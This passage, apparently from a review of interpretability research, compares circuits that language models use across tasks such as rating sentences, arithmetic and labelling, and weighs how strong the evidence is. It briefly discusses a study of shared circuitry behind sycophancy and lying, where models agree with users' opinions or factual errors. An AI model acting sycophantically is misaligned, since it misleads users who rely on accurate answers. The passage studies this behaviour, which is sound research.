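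The study covered five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and five kinds of judgment: whether a sentence is acceptable, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, which response is better, and how positive a review is. It used a form of EAP that treats token positions separately. The metric was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one.

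In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 edges in a corrupted run recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. In Gemma-3-12B, recovery stayed near zero on the tasks of judging responses and reviews, so the circuits for those tasks are a poor basis for comparison. Any two tasks in this model shared about half or more of their components. Repeating the search on two halves of one task's data gave at least as much overlap as between tasks, so differences between samples can't explain the sharing between tasks.

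The researchers compared the rating and label formats on the same data. Of the 17 heads they analysed for sentence acceptability in Gemma-3-12B, three were in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the label circuit. They interpret the shared heads as an evaluator and the rest as putting the judgment into the required format. Shifting the output of head 45.3, one of the shared heads, along a chosen direction changed a similarity rating from 3 to 4.

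It is less clear that the shared part is specific to judging. For the ablation test, the researchers combined the shared parts from three of the tasks. In three of the five models, the combined part contained no attention heads, only two to eight MLP blocks. Every circuit in the study of formal and functional tasks included all the MLP blocks, so it is not surprising that both judging formats share some of them.

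The random control described earlier only partly addresses this worry, because removing random components can also do a lot of damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the shared part cut accuracy on true/false claims from 78.5% to 47.5%, and removing random components cut it to 48.7% on average. Because the two losses are similar, the study counts the shared part as separate from factual knowledge, even though the model can no longer check facts without it. The result for Gemma-3-27B is more convincing, because removing its three shared MLP blocks didn't lower its accuracy on medical questions.

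### How strong the evidence is

| Comparison | How the researchers found the parts | Test beyond overlap | Path patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and functional tasks | EAP-IG | Cross-task faithfulness | No |
| Arithmetic and language | EAP-IG | Cross-task faithfulness | No |
| Numbers and months | Ablation, then path patching | Cross-task performance, with IOI as a control | Yes |
| Text and images | A version of EAP-IG | Exchanging parts of circuits, with a random baseline | No |
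| Sycophancy and lying | Differences in head outputs | Patching and ablation, with random heads as a control | Yes, most fully in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 |
| Rating and labelling | Position-aware EAP | Ablation, with random components as a control | No |

None of these comparisons used information-flow routes.

Some findings in these studies rest on overlap alone. The clearest example is the MLP backbone shared by all ten formal and functional tasks, because the researchers did not test what it does. The link between agreeing with opinions and agreeing with factual errors also rests mainly on overlap, since ablation gave inconsistent results.

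The similarity between sums in digits and sums in words has better support, because the circuit for each task also works on the other. The evidence for the sequence tasks also includes path patching and an unrelated control, but only in GPT-2 small. Path patching is evidence that sycophancy and true/false judgments share connections in two larger models, but ablating the shared heads can change the model's behavior on one task without affecting the other.
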